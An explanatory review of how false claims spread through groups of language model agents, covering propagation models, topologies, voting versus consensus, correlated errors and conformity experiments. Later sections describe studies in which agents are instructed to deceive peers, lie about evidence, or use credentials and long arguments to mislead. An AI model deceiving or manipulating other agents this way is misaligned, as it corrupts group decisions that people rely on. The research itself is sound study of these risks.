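# How misleading context affects groups of language model agents: the base model and the interaction design

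## How an error enters and spreads in a group of language model agents

A multi-agent system is a group of software agents that work on a shared task by exchanging messages. In a system built on language models, each agent is a large language model (a program trained to predict the next word of a text) with its own instructions, its own context (the text the model reads before it writes) and often tools such as a search engine. Agents that run on the same model can still behave differently because they have different instructions and have read different things.

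Suppose a local newspaper sets up three agents to produce short articles. A researcher searches the web and writes notes, a checker reads the notes and flags problems, and a writer uses the notes and the flagged problems to write an article. Some commercial products divide work in a similar way. Anthropic's Research feature, built on its Claude models, has a lead agent that plans the work and hands parts of it to subagents running in parallel. The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents* also shows a separate subagent for citations.

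Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, write a system of language model agents as S = (A, E, C, Ω). A is the set of agents and E is the environment they share. C is the communication topology, meaning who can send messages to whom, and Ω is the orchestration policy, which covers how the agents' outputs become one result and when the work stops. The base model is the language model inside each agent, which turns everything the agent has read so far into its next action. The interaction design is everything else about the group, including C, Ω, the roles, the instructions, the speaking order and the number of turns. An engineer can change either one without changing the other, so when a group gets something wrong, it helps to know which one to change.

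### One false statement in four steps

The newspaper wants a piece about a bridge that opened in 1983, and one web page gives the year as 1938.

The false year first has to enter some agent's context. Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026), in *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, list several routes besides web search, including document retrieval, misreading, hostile agents and hallucination (a fluent invention by the model). Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, give a hypothetical example of misreading in which a forecasting agent reads "10.5K units" on a bar chart as "105K units". Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, would call the wrong web page a factuality error, because it contradicts an outside reference, and the misread chart a faithfulness error, because the agent's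 claim contradicts the evidence it had. A better base model would misread fewer charts, but it could do much less about a wrong web page unless it had learned the correct year in training. The interaction design matters more for the wrong page, because it determines whether only the researcher sees the page or all three agents receive it in the search results.

The exposed agent then has to repeat the false year, and it may not. A researcher that finds 1938 on one page and 1983 on four others may well write down 1983. In *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026) track a single claim through four states that can be observed in the messages: an agent has not received the claim, has received it without asserting it, asserts or forwards it as true, or has explicitly rejected it. Whether an agent repeats a claim depends mostly on what the base model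 knows and how much weight it gives to its context. Instructions also have some influence, since an operator can tell the researcher to record a date only when two sources agree.

Next, another agent adopts the claim. Xie and colleagues count adoption only when the claim becomes a commitment or a premise in the agent's own output, so quoting it to reject it does not count. If the article calls the bridge "nearly ninety years old", the writer has adopted 1938 without printing it, and a search for that year would miss the error. In Reid and colleagues' supply-chain story, a procurement agent orders raw materials for 105,000 units, a planning agent rearranges the factory, and a logistics agent books trucks and warehouses, all without needing to mention the chart.

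Repetition makes this worse. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists it among the causes of cascades, along with storing and reusing unverified claims. If the checker approves the researcher's notes, the writer sees two agents agree on 1938. Both rely on the same web page, so the checker's agreement adds no evidence, but the messages may not show this. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) describes the end state as a collective false consensus, which grows as more agents repeat and endorse one unsupported claim.

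Both the base model and the interaction design act at the adoption step. Xie and colleagues describe it with an equation borrowed from the study of epidemics:

sᵢ(t+1) = (1 − δ)·sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t))·[1 − ∏ⱼ(1 − β·sⱼ(t))]

Here sᵢ(t) is the probability that agent i has adopted the claim at round t, and the product runs over the agents j whose messages agent i reads. β is the chance that one message asserting the claim leads its reader to adopt it, and δ is the rate at which agents drop the claim. With β = 0.37, an agent that reads one peer asserting the claim adopts it with probability 0.37. An agent that reads three such peers adopts it with probability 1 − 0.63³, or about 0.75, which is about twice the risk even though every agent runs the same model.

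β does not seem to be a property of the base model alone, because its fitted value changes with how the agents are connected. When Xie and colleagues fitted the equation to the spread they observed, β was 0.92 in a chain, 0.67 in a star and 0.37 in a fully connected group. One possible reason is that an agent gives more weight to a message when it is the only one it receives. Another is that the formula treats every message as an independent chance of adoption, so if a tenth message adds little to the effect of the first nine, the fitted β will be lower. Despite the lower β, the false claim had reached 98% of agents in the fully connected group by the end, against 92% in the chain.

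Niu and colleagues ran a test in which the chance of adoption per reader was constant. Six instances of the model grok-4.3 answered 36 invented questions with two options each, and the experimenters planted a false answer in one agent. They arranged the agents in a ring, where each had two neighbours, then in a graph where each had four, and finally with every agent connected to all five others. The average number of neighbours that immediately adopted the false answer rose from 0.667 to 1.333 to 1.667, but the share of exposed neighbours that did so stayed at exactly one third. The share was constant because each agent saw a reliability score for its own source and a score of 0.80 for the peer's, and the model followed the scores in all 420 decisions. Two of the six agents had private scores below 0.80. The experiment therefore measured the effect of extra links when the model's response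 is fixed. It did not measure how easily grok-4.3 adopts false claims in ordinary use.

In studies that compare models, how often agents adopt an error differs between them. Mazumder, Roy Dipta and colleagues (2026), in *AgentCollabBench*, put a false fact into one agent's context and had a separate model judge whether each later response relied on it. In teams running on GPT-4.1 mini, 17.7% of those responses relied on the false fact, compared with 40.3% in teams running on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

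The decision rule is the last step, and it determines whether the error reaches the group's final answer. At the newspaper, the writer's text is the article, so if the writer has adopted 1938, the paper prints it, whatever the checker concluded. If each of the three agents had named a year and the operator had taken the most common one, a researcher who alone named 1938 would have been outvoted two to one. The base model plays no part in counting votes, but it matters when an agent makes the final decision, because that agent has to weigh what it has read.

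### Communication structures

A communication structure is a graph in which an arrow from one agent to another means that the second reads the first's messages. The names for the common shapes vary slightly between papers.

In a chain, each agent reads only the agent before it. The researcher hands notes to the checker, and the checker hands a corrected version to the writer. A false statement can spread only along the chain, and every agent on the way has a chance to stop it. In a star, which Kim and colleagues call centralized, one central agent exchanges messages with all the others, and they do not write to one another. The central agent can compare everything it receives, but an error there reaches everyone. In a fully connected group, every agent reads every other, as in most debates between agents. A hierarchy, or tree, has several levels, with a manager above team leads and team leads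 above workers, and messages pass between each agent and those directly above or below it.

In a converging graph, separate branches meet at a single agent, which has to merge their outputs. Mazumder and colleagues describe three agents that prepare a piece of software for release. A configuration manager specifies a verified container image (a packaged copy of a program), a security auditor working from other material specifies a different image, and a deployment engineer combines both messages into a complete and valid file that omits the verified image. The merge loses a true requirement here, but a false statement could displace a true one in the same way. A hierarchy in which workers report upward has a merging point at every manager, so a real system can fit more than one of these descriptions.

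Agents may also have no links to one another and send their answers straight to an aggregator. Kim and colleagues report that such independent groups amplified errors 17.2 times, against 4.4 times for a star whose central agent checked the work. These figures are estimates of how much extra work coordination failures caused, based on the text the agents produced along the way. When the researchers divided the group's failure rate by that of a single agent, the ratios were much smaller, at roughly 1.1 to 1.3. The aggregator in the independent groups only joined the answers together, and a majority vote over the same answers might have done better.

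### Decision rules

In *Voting or Consensus?*, Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025) compare two families of rules for deciding a group's answer. Under voting, several candidate answers stay open during the discussion and the agents choose among them at the end. In a simple vote, each agent picks one answer and the most common one wins. Other versions let agents rank the answers, approve as many as they like, or divide 25 points among them. Under consensus, the agents work on one shared answer until more than half, more than two thirds, or all of them agree, depending on the rule. Under another rule, the final-agent rule, one designated agent reads what the others wrote and gives the answer, as the newspaper's writer does.

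Labels for decision rules can be misleading. In Becker and colleagues' experiments, the "consensus" answer is the one the last speaker holds at the final turn. This is effectively a final-agent rule, and it makes speaking order matter in a way it would not under unanimity.

Whether a group decides by voting or by consensus matters even when nobody has planted anything false. Kaesberg and colleagues tested groups of three Llama 3 8B agents. On a set of murder mysteries, the groups averaged 54.8% correct under voting and 28.4% under consensus, but on MMLU-Pro, a test of specialist knowledge, consensus led by 36.0% to 31.1%. The comparison was meant to vary only the rule, but voting groups also had more discussion, averaging 3.38 rounds against 1.42 for consensus groups. The base model may also affect which rule is better. *L-MAD* (2026) reports that in legal reasoning, consensus generally did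 better with models of 30 billion parameters or more, while voting did better with models of about 8 billion, which tended to adopt the first or dominant line of reasoning. Kaesberg and colleagues' MMLU-Pro result suggests that this pattern does not hold for every kind of task, since their 8-billion-parameter model did better under consensus.

### A majority vote worked through

A small calculation shows how model quality and the number of agents exposed to misleading context together affect a group's answer. Three agents answer a yes-or-no question without reading one another's answers, and the majority answer wins. Each agent is right with probability 0.8 if it has not been exposed and 0.4 if it has.

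With no exposed agents, the group is right if all three agents are right (0.8³ = 0.512) or exactly two are (3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384), for a total probability of 0.896. With one exposed agent, the group is right if both unexposed agents are right (0.64). If only one of them is right (0.32), the exposed agent's vote decides the majority and is right with probability 0.4. The total is 0.64 + 0.32 × 0.4 = 0.768. The same reasoning gives 0.544 for two exposed agents and 0.352 for three.

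The same example can be repeated with a more robust base model, which is equally accurate on clean questions but whose accuracy falls only to 0.6 when it reads the misleading text.

| Exposed agents | Accuracy falls to 0.4 | Accuracy falls to 0.6 | Gain from the sturdier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.896 | 0.896 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.768 | 0.832 | 0.064 |
| 2 | 0.544 | 0.744 | 0.200 |
| 3 | 0.352 | 0.648 | 0.296 |

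The value of the better model therefore depends on how many agents are exposed. The two models do equally well on clean questions. With one exposed agent, the gain is modest, because the two clean agents usually outvote the third. With all three exposed, the gain is large, partly because 0.4 and 0.6 lie on opposite sides of one half. A majority vote of three agents is less accurate than a single agent when each is right with probability 0.4, and more accurate when each is right with probability 0.6.

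Changing the design can improve accuracy more than changing the model. With the weaker model, accuracy rises from 0.352 to 0.768 if only one of the three agents reads the misleading document instead of all three. Switching to the sturdier model while all three still read it raises accuracy only to 0.648. The decision rule also matters. With the weaker model, choosing one agent's answer at random instead of taking a vote would lower accuracy from 0.768 to 0.667 when one agent is exposed, but raise it from 0.352 to 0.4 when all three are.

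These figures are exposure-matched baselines. They give the accuracy of the same number of answers, with the same share of exposed agents, but without discussion. Discussion has helped only if a debate is more accurate than the matching baseline, and Becker and colleagues found that it was not when one agent in three was exposed.

### When the agents make the same mistakes

The calculation multiplies probabilities, which is valid only if the agents err independently. Once the question and each agent's exposure are fixed, one agent's mistake must not make another's more likely. Condorcet's jury theorem, the classical result on majority voting, also assumes independence. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) lists this assumption with two others, that all voters are equally competent and that each is more often right than wrong. The example violates both of these, because exposure makes the agents unequally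 competent and an exposed agent is right with a probability of only 0.4. The calculation needs neither of them, so it still holds as long as the agents err independently.

Agents that share a base model share its training data and blind spots. Reid and colleagues imagine five fraud-detection agents, all variants of one model, that miss the same new scheme and report high confidence because they all agree. Li and Hai (2026) measured such shared errors in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*. They had 28 models approve or reject items whose correct verdict was known, such as factual claims, solutions to mathematical problems and short programs. When they asked one model the same question repeatedly with some randomness in its output, the errors had a median correlation of 1.00 and a mean of 0.84, and a majority vote among three answers was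 hardly better than a single answer. Models from different families also shared many errors, with correlations near 0.6.

*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives a formula for what such correlation costs. If N agents are each right with probability p, and the average correlation between their correctness is ρ, the share of them that is right has variance

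p(1 − p)/N × (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Suppose each agent answers correctly with probability p, and the correctness of any two agents' answers has correlation ρ. When ρ is zero, the variance of the share of correct answers approaches zero as agents are added, and if p is above one half, the majority becomes more likely to be correct. When ρ is positive, the variance approaches p(1 − p)ρ instead. At ρ = 0.5, that limit equals the variance for two independent agents, so adding more agents cannot reduce the variance below that level.

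In the extreme case, agents with the same context always give the same answer. The weaker model's figures for zero to three exposed agents then become 0.8, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.4. Even with no agents exposed, the vote is no more accurate than a single clean agent. One exposed agent doesn't change the result, because the two clean ones always agree and outvote it, but a second lowers the figure by the full 0.4. Using the sturdier model would make no difference unless at least two agents were exposed. Real groups probably fall between this extreme and full independence. Li and Hai asked one model the same question repeatedly, whereas agents in a team have different roles and read different documents, which should weaken the correlation somewhat.

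### Honest error and deliberate deception

The exposed agents described so far were trying to answer correctly. Becker and colleagues call such a setting benign, meaning that every agent follows the same procedure, none intends to deceive, and the false material comes only from what some of them read. In other experiments, researchers instruct an agent to mislead its peers. Its messages may look like those of an honest agent with a bad source, but the honest agent can still be right, as in the 0.4 above, and can change its answer when a peer produces better evidence. An agent told to mislead has no reason to do either, and it can choose its arguments for their effect on its peers.

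If one of the three voters always gives the wrong answer on purpose, the group is right only when both others are. The probability of this is 0.64, compared with 0.768 when the third voter is honest but exposed to misleading context. With two deliberately wrong voters, the group is never right. A base model that better resists false documents does not improve the vote of a deceiver, whose task is to produce them. It can help only by making the other agents harder for the deceiver to persuade, which makes no difference in a vote without discussion.

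*When Truth Is Distributed* (2026) examines groups of communicating agents in which each agent holds part of the evidence and one agent with an important part lies about it. Honest agents adopted the false evidence and passed it along, and could keep relaying it after the deceiver had left the group. Since removing the deceiver is then not enough to stop the spread, the paper recommends that designers distinguish first-hand evidence from repeated claims and check where each piece of evidence came from.

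## One model facing a unanimous wrong majority

Researchers can measure how much the base model contributes when an agent adopts a peer's error by writing the peers' answers in advance, putting them in the prompt and changing only the model. The method comes from Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, in which one real participant sat among seven to nine actors and everyone said aloud which of three lines matched a fourth. On some trials all the actors gave the same wrong answer before the participant spoke, and participants repeated it about 32% of the time. When one actor gave the right answer, the figure fell to about 5.5%.

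### Seven peers with the same wrong answer

Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, ran a version of this experiment on 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The models, from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, had 3 to 72 billion parameters. They answered nine sets of multiple-choice questions, including science questions, logic puzzles and a text version of Asch's task that drew the lines as rows of equals signs.

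The model first answered each question alone, and the researchers kept only the questions it answered correctly. In a fresh context that did not include its earlier answer, the model then read each remaining question followed by the answers of seven "previous participants", who all chose the same wrong letter and gave no reasons. The model had to reply with a letter only. The conformity rate is the share of these trials in which the model chose the participants' letter. A different wrong answer counts as not conforming.

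The average conformity rate was 13.3%, less than half the human figure. Llama-3.2-3B, one of the two smallest models, conformed 40.8% of the time, and no other model exceeded 16.9%.

The comparison with people is loose, because Asch's participants could easily see the right answer and the smaller models often could not. On the text version of the line task, models with up to 4 billion parameters were right only 48% of the time when alone, compared with 33% for guessing among three lines. If a model with that accuracy could solve some questions and guessed the rest, it would solve 22% and guess another 26% correctly. More than half of the questions that passed the first stage would then be lucky guesses, and Asch did not measure how often people abandon those. Five of the 12 models conformed more often than Asch's participants on this task, and all five had 8 billion parameters or fewer. Models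 with at least 27 billion parameters got 96% right alone, so the comparison is fairer for them.

### Size, family, difficulty and reasoning

Larger models conformed less on average. On eight of the nine question sets, the conformity rate was 27.8% for the two smallest models, 10.4% for the six models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and 7.1% for the four larger ones. However, the correlation between size and conformity across all 12 models was −0.47, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero with so few models. Soffer and colleagues argue that size matters because larger models can solve more of the questions. Part of this argument has good support, since individual models tended to conform most on the question sets that the other models found hardest. But a model's overall accuracy predicted its conformity no better than its size did, so the explanation is plausible but not established.

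Difficulty also seems to matter for the newest commercial models. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, tested six of them, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. They had each model fill in a missing word in a sentence 100 times to find out which words it would write unprompted. Then they made it choose between two words, first alone and then after reading that other participants had all picked the word it chose less often. With ten participants, the share of trials in which the model chose that word rose by an average of 49 percentage points if the word was one of the model's own common answers, 30 points if the model had never written it but it was close in meaning to the model's most common answer, and zero if it was far in meaning. Most of the effect was present with five participants, and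 a single participant produced a rise of 22 points for the model's common answers. None of these words is strictly wrong, so the experiment does not measure how often frontier models give up correct answers, but it does suggest that peers mostly move a model between answers it already treats as plausible.

The September study had too few models of equal size to separate the effect of family from that of size. Weng, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, allow a closer comparison with an earlier benchmark, BenchForm, which has 3,299 reasoning questions. They tested 11 models, each answering after six scripted peers. When all six peers were wrong, Qwen2-72B gave wrong answers to 28.9% of the questions it had answered correctly alone, compared with 14.7% for Llama3-70B and 9.2% for Llama3.1-70B. The smaller models in the same three families, with 7 or 8 billion parameters,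 had rates of 95.3%, 61.1% and 35.3%, respectively. The rates therefore differed widely between families at similar sizes, and also between sizes within each family. Weng and colleagues suspect that training data and alignment methods explain the differences between families, but developers publish too little about either to check.

Asking for step-by-step reasoning before the answer cut the average conformity rate in the September study from 13.3% to 6.7%. It also made the relationship between model size and conformity clearer, with a correlation of −0.78. But the peers in that study were never unanimously correct, so its results cannot show whether reasoning made the models better at judging peers' answers or only less influenced by them.

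### Labels on the peers

The same study tested whether it matters who the peers appear to be. Soffer and colleagues added a sentence to the instructions telling the model which group it belonged to, and put a group label next to each peer's answer without changing the answers. In the test of model families, for example, a Qwen model was told that it was a Qwen model and that the seven peers were either Qwen models or GPT models. In another test, the groups were just called Blue and Green.

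| Label | Conformity when peers share the model's label | Conformity when peers have the other label |
|---|---|---|
| Own model family or GPT | 16.4% | 6.9% |
| AI or human | 17.4% | 11.8% |
| Group Blue or Group Green | 16.4% | 4.2% |

Without labels, the conformity rate was 13.3%. Labelling the peers as members of the model's own family raised it only slightly, and that increase might be chance. The difference between own-family and GPT labels is much clearer, with own-family labels producing more than twice as much conformity. The colour labels had an even larger effect, although they gave no information about anyone's reliability. This suggests that the models were discounting outsiders in general rather than applying a specific belief about GPT models.

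Step-by-step reasoning shrank these effects, and Soffer and colleagues describe most of them as gone. Most of the remaining shifts relative to unlabelled peers are too small to distinguish from chance. But models using reasoning still followed wrong peers more often when those peers were labelled as their own family (8.1% of the time) than when they were labelled as GPT (4.7%).

Labels are part of the interaction design, though an engineer may add them without thinking of them as a design choice. If every agent in a team runs on the same model and the messages are labelled to show this, an agent will probably give more weight to its peers' agreement, even though the shared errors that Li and Hai measured make that agreement weak evidence. Claims of reliability had a similar effect. When the instructions did not mention the model's own status, wrong peers labelled "safety-audited" persuaded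 the model 20.0% of the time, compared with 8.0% for wrong peers labelled "unaudited", although the model could not check either label.

### One peer who gives the right answer

In Asch's experiment, a single ally removed most of the pressure to conform. In the September study, changing one of the seven unlabelled peers to the right answer left average conformity almost unchanged, at 14.1%. Five of the 12 models, each with 14 billion parameters or fewer, conformed more often with an ally than without one. The four largest models all conformed less often, but by no more than 3.5 points.

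Adding more allies did reduce conformity. In the largest models, it fell from 7.1% with no allies to 4.3% with two and 0.3% with four. In the two smallest models, it fell from 27.8% to 25.2% with two allies and 3.5% with four. The small models' conformity fell mostly once allies were a majority, four out of seven, so these models behaved roughly as if they were counting votes, while the large ones gave a correct minority some weight.

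A label on the ally could increase conformity. When the wrong majority shared the model's label and the one correct peer did not, conformity averaged 21.4%, compared with 16.7% when no one dissented. Weng and colleagues also found a case in which an ally increased conformity. After six peers had built up a good record, Qwen2-72B followed their wrong answer about 30% of the time, and this rose to 39.9% when one of the six dissented. Neither study establishes why. Adding one accurate checker to a team of small models may therefore not help if the other agents have already agreed on an error.

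### Harmful and beneficial revision

So far the peers have been wrong and the model has been right to ignore them, but peers in real groups are often right. Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, tested both wrong and right peers with four open-weight models and 2,500 questions from seven sets. Each model answered once, read short statements from six named peers, such as "I am leaning toward (D)", and then answered again with its first answer still in the conversation.

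When all six peers gave the same wrong answer, the models changed 62.9% of their correct answers to wrong ones. When all six gave the right answer, the models changed 51.5% of their wrong answers to right ones. Qu and colleagues compare both figures with a mixed condition, in which three peers gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one. In that condition, the models changed 15.6% of their correct answers to wrong ones and 32.7% of their wrong answers to right ones. Unanimous wrong peers raised the rate of harmful changes by 47.3 percentage points, while unanimous right peers raised the rate of beneficial changes by 18.8. The paper concludes that models are easier to mislead than to correct.

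Part of this asymmetry comes from the choice of baseline. In the mixed condition, the right answer already has three votes and no wrong answer has more than one. Moving to six correct peers therefore adds three votes for the right answer, while moving to six wrong peers adds at least five for a wrong one. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (Hu and Qu, 2026) used the same pool of questions, the same four models and two smaller ones, but included a more neutral baseline in which the model was asked to double-check its answer. That produced 10.3% harmful and 7.6% beneficial revision. Against this baseline, the asymmetry disappears, since six peers identified only as "Person 1", "Person 2" and so on raised harmful revision by 47.1 points, to 57.4%, and beneficial revision by 47.9 points, to 55.5%.

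Even with equal rates, peers can make a model worse, because a model that is usually right has more correct answers to lose than wrong ones to fix. Suppose a model is right with probability a when alone, and its peers are always unanimous and right with probability q. If h is the harmful revision rate when they are wrong and b the beneficial revision rate when they are right, the model's accuracy after reading them is

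a + q(1 − a)b − (1 − q)ah

This assumes that the peers are equally reliable on questions the model gets right and on those it gets wrong, that the model never abandons a right answer when its peers are unanimously right, and that it never switches from a wrong answer to a right one when they are unanimously wrong. If h and b are equal, the model gains only when q is greater than a, meaning its peers are right more often than it is.

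The four models had very different revision rates, so the formula gives very different results for them. The table uses the rates measured for each model without authority labels and sets a to 0.6 for all four so that only the revision rates vary.

| Model | Harmful revision | Beneficial revision | Accuracy if peers are right 50% of the time | Accuracy if peers are right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
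| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.5% | 98.2% | 0.510 | 0.896 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.6% | 59.0% | 0.479 | 0.765 |
| Mistral-7B | 61.3% | 39.9% | 0.496 | 0.707 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 18.4% | 5.0% | 0.555 | 0.607 |
| A model that never revises | 0% | 0% | 0.600 | 0.600 |

Gemma-2-9B has by far the lowest rate of harmful revision of the four models, and Qwen2.5-7B has the highest. The ranking reverses when peers are reliable, because Qwen2.5-7B accepts nearly every correction and Gemma-2-9B almost none. A model that never revises avoids every harmful revision but also misses every correction. That is the best policy of all when peers are right half the time and the worst when they are right 90% of the time. Qwen2.5-7B benefits from its peers when they are right more than 59% of the time. The threshold for Gemma-2-9B is 85%, because it rejects good advice even more consistently than bad.

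Some models benefit more from correct peers without being misled much more often by wrong ones. In BenchForm, Llama3.1-70B and Llama3.1-405B had almost the same harmful rates, at 9.2% and 10.0%, so a test with only wrong peers would have shown little difference between them. But when all six peers were right, the larger model corrected 29.0% of its errors and the smaller one only 12.0%.

Step-by-step reasoning also looks less helpful when both rates are reported. In Qu and colleagues' experiment, it cut harmful revision from 63.9% to 36.5% and beneficial revision from 52.7% to 32.5%. (These figures include the trials in which one peer had a title such as "team leader".) Asking the model to reflect and answer a third time cut harmful revision to 41.2% and beneficial revision to 33.4%. If the model's accuracy alone is again 0.6, the peers would have to be right about 65% of the time to be useful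 with neither prompt, 63% with reasoning and 65% with reflection. The prompts made the models revise less often but hardly changed how well they told good advice from bad. Reasoning could still help by raising the model's accuracy before it sees the peers' answers. Training a model to resist peers also risks suppressing good revisions along with bad ones.

### From scripted peers to real groups

These percentages may not generalize even from one scripted experiment to another. In Qu and colleagues' test, Qwen2.5-7B gave up 95.5% of its correct answers and Llama-3.1-8B gave up 79.6%. Neither model conformed more than 16.9% of the time in Soffer and colleagues' test. The two measures differ slightly, because harmful revision counts a change to any wrong answer, but that is unlikely to explain a gap this large. The question sets also overlap. On ARC-Challenge, which both studies used, the four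 models in Qu and colleagues' test still gave up an average of 57.5% of their correct answers.

The prompt is a more likely cause. Qu and colleagues showed the model its first answer, told it that other people had answered, and said that it could keep or change its own. A model may treat this as a hint that something was wrong. But asking the model to double-check had little effect in Hu and Qu's experiment, and in BenchForm, Qwen2-7B's conformity rate reached 95.3% in a test where the peers answered before it did. Whatever the cause, the conformity rate cannot be a fixed property of the base model.

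The models seem to treat a stated answer as evidence, whoever states it, so their conformity may not be a response to peers. When Hu and Qu replaced the speakers with six lines that only stated the wrong answer, the models gave up 66.5% of their correct answers, more than they did for six numbered people. Attributing the lines to a panel of expert professors raised this to 79.4%, and presenting the same answer as a retrieved reference gave 80.4%. In a smaller test with two models, one speaker repeating a wrong answer six times had more effect than six different speakers (74.7% against 62.7%). In a group of agents, a false document and a false message from another agent may therefore do similar damage, and one claim copied through several messages can have the effect of a majority.

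Soffer and colleagues defend scripted peers by arguing that a model reads only text, so it cannot tell a scripted answer from a live one with the same wording. This is correct, but live peers usually explain their answers instead of giving only a letter. A fluent argument may make a wrong answer more persuasive, and it may help a right answer even more, because the reader can check the steps. Qu and colleagues suggest that the lack of reasons is one cause of the limited beneficial revision they found. Experiments with bare scripted answers therefore do not show whether harmful or beneficial revision would increase more in a live debate.

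Scripted peers also cannot change their answers, even when the model gives the right one. In a live group, a right answer might lead one or two of the others to switch. The results with several allies suggest that two of seven peers switching would cut the remaining pressure on a large model by more than a third, but that a group of small models might need three or four to switch before the wrong answer lost its influence.

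The conformity rate applies only when the majority is unanimous and wrong. If seven peers each err independently with probability 0.2, they will all be wrong about once in 78,000 questions, but peers that share a model and a false document could all be wrong far more often.

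## Peers with a track record, and whether size or training helps

In a long-running team, an agent's context includes its peers' earlier messages, which may affect how readily it accepts their next ones. Song, Pala and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure*, built a test called KAIROS to measure this. A model takes a simulated quiz with scripted peers, and the experimenters control how often those peers agreed with it in the past and what they answer now.

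### A quiz built from the model's own answers

KAIROS has 3,000 multiple-choice questions on reasoning, knowledge, common sense and creative problem-solving. The model first answers each question alone. To estimate how sure it is, the researchers run it repeatedly with random parts of the network switched off and average the probabilities it gives to each option. They then compute the entropy, −Σ pₖ log pₖ, where pₖ is the average probability of option k. Entropy is low when one option has nearly all the probability, and answers with entropy below the dataset's median count as confident.

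The researchers then write a quiz for that model. The prompt opens with earlier rounds, in which the peers agreed with the model 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the time. On the current question, each peer does one of three things. A supporting peer repeats the model's answer, even if it was wrong. A hard opponent picks the wrong option the model rated most likely, apart from its own answer. An easy opponent gives the correct answer if the model was wrong, and the least likely wrong option if the model was right.

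Since the three behaviours are equally common, a peer is right about a third of the time, whether or not the model was right. The history doesn't help the model tell good peers from bad, because the experimenters set it independently of what the peers do on the current question. Most models will therefore lose accuracy in KAIROS if they listen to their peers at all, and the size of the loss would change with better peers.

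Song and colleagues report four measures. Accuracy is the share of questions the model gets right, alone or with peers. Resistance is the share of its right answers that stay right, which is 100% minus the harmful revision rate. Utility is the share of its wrong answers that become right, or the beneficial revision rate. Robustness is the relative change in accuracy:

(accuracy with peers − accuracy alone) / accuracy alone

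A model whose accuracy falls from 60% to 54% has a robustness of −10%. Utility includes some corrections that no peer suggested. When peers with no record of agreement repeated Qwen2.5-14B's wrong answer, the model switched to the right one 9.2% of the time.

### A history of agreement

The first version of the study covered three Qwen2.5 models, with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, and two Llama models, with 3 and 8 billion. The effect of the history is clear in the results for Qwen2.5-14B.

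| What the peers do now | Right answers kept if the peers never agreed before | Right answers kept if the peers always agreed before |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the model's answer | 95.4% | 99.2% |
| Give its most likely wrong option | 67.5% | 54.0% |
| Give its least likely wrong option | 73.6% | 51.2% |

When peers that had always agreed with the model turned against it, the model gave up nearly half of its right answers. It did so about as often for an option it had found unlikely as for one it had found plausible. The frontier models that Rajasekaran and Vasileiou tested behaved differently, since their peers had no effect when they proposed a word far from anything the model would write. (Some KAIROS questions have only two options, so the likely and unlikely wrong answers are then the same.)

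A good record also made the model slightly more likely to accept corrections. When peers gave the right answer to a question the model had got wrong, it switched to that answer 67.1% of the time if they had never agreed before and 72.5% if they always had. When the peers were wrong, the same record lowered the model's resistance by 13 to 22 percentage points.

Song and colleagues called this record "trust", but it measures agreement with the model, not accuracy. A peer that shared all the model's past mistakes has a better record than one that corrected them. *Measuring and Mitigating Rapport Bias of Large Language Models*, the version presented at ICLR 2026, uses "rapport" instead. Agents that share a base model would probably build rapport quickly, because they tend to make the same mistakes.

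### Expertise, length and rhetoric

KAIROS varies what peers answer. *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (Ko, Shin and colleagues, 2026) also varies how peers argue. In this study, one representative agent read the opinions of five peers, each with a supporting argument, and gave the final answer. Some peers had secret instructions to argue for a wrong answer, and the rest tried to solve the problem. The questions covered social bias, specialist knowledge and the choice of software tools.

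Most of the six models Ko and colleagues tested as representatives withstood one or two adversaries, but their accuracy fell sharply when there were three. When all five peers were adversaries, Gemma3 12B was right less than 10% of the time. A majority vote among the five peers would also fail once three of them gave the same wrong answer, so using a representative added little protection at that point. Using a reasoning model as the representative did not remove the problem.

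To vary expertise, the researchers changed the model that the adversaries ran on without telling the representative. A representative running on Qwen2.5 7B did worse against three adversaries running on Qwen2.5 14B than against three running on its own model. A 14B representative did better against 7B adversaries. In several tasks, Qwen 14B adversaries hurt the performance of Qwen representatives more than GPT-4o adversaries did, and Ko and colleagues suggest that a shared style makes an argument more persuasive. They describe the effect of capability as "perceived expertise", but a larger model may write better false arguments, or follow the instruction to mislead more reliably, without seeming more expert.

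Long arguments did more damage than short ones, even when they came from a single adversary. As the argument grew from one sentence to three paragraphs, the 7B representative lost 3 to 4 percentage points on the questions about social bias. On the same set of questions, the 14B representative lost about 10 points when the text stated the answer and almost nothing when the text left it open. Three paragraphs can contain more invented evidence than one sentence, so this experiment cannot separate the effect of length from that of content.

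Ko and colleagues also told all three adversaries to stress their credentials, argue in a formal logical style or appeal to emotion, and compared each style with neutral arguments from three adversaries. None of the styles lowered the 7B representative's accuracy further, and on some questions it did slightly better. The 14B representative did worse in every area of specialist knowledge when the adversaries stressed credentials or logic. On the social bias questions with no stated answer, all three styles lowered its accuracy, by up to 7 points. Ko and colleagues conclude that larger models are more sensitive to persuasion. But the 7B model may look less sensitive because three neutral adversaries had already misled it on most of the questions where it could be misled.

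### False memories shared by a group

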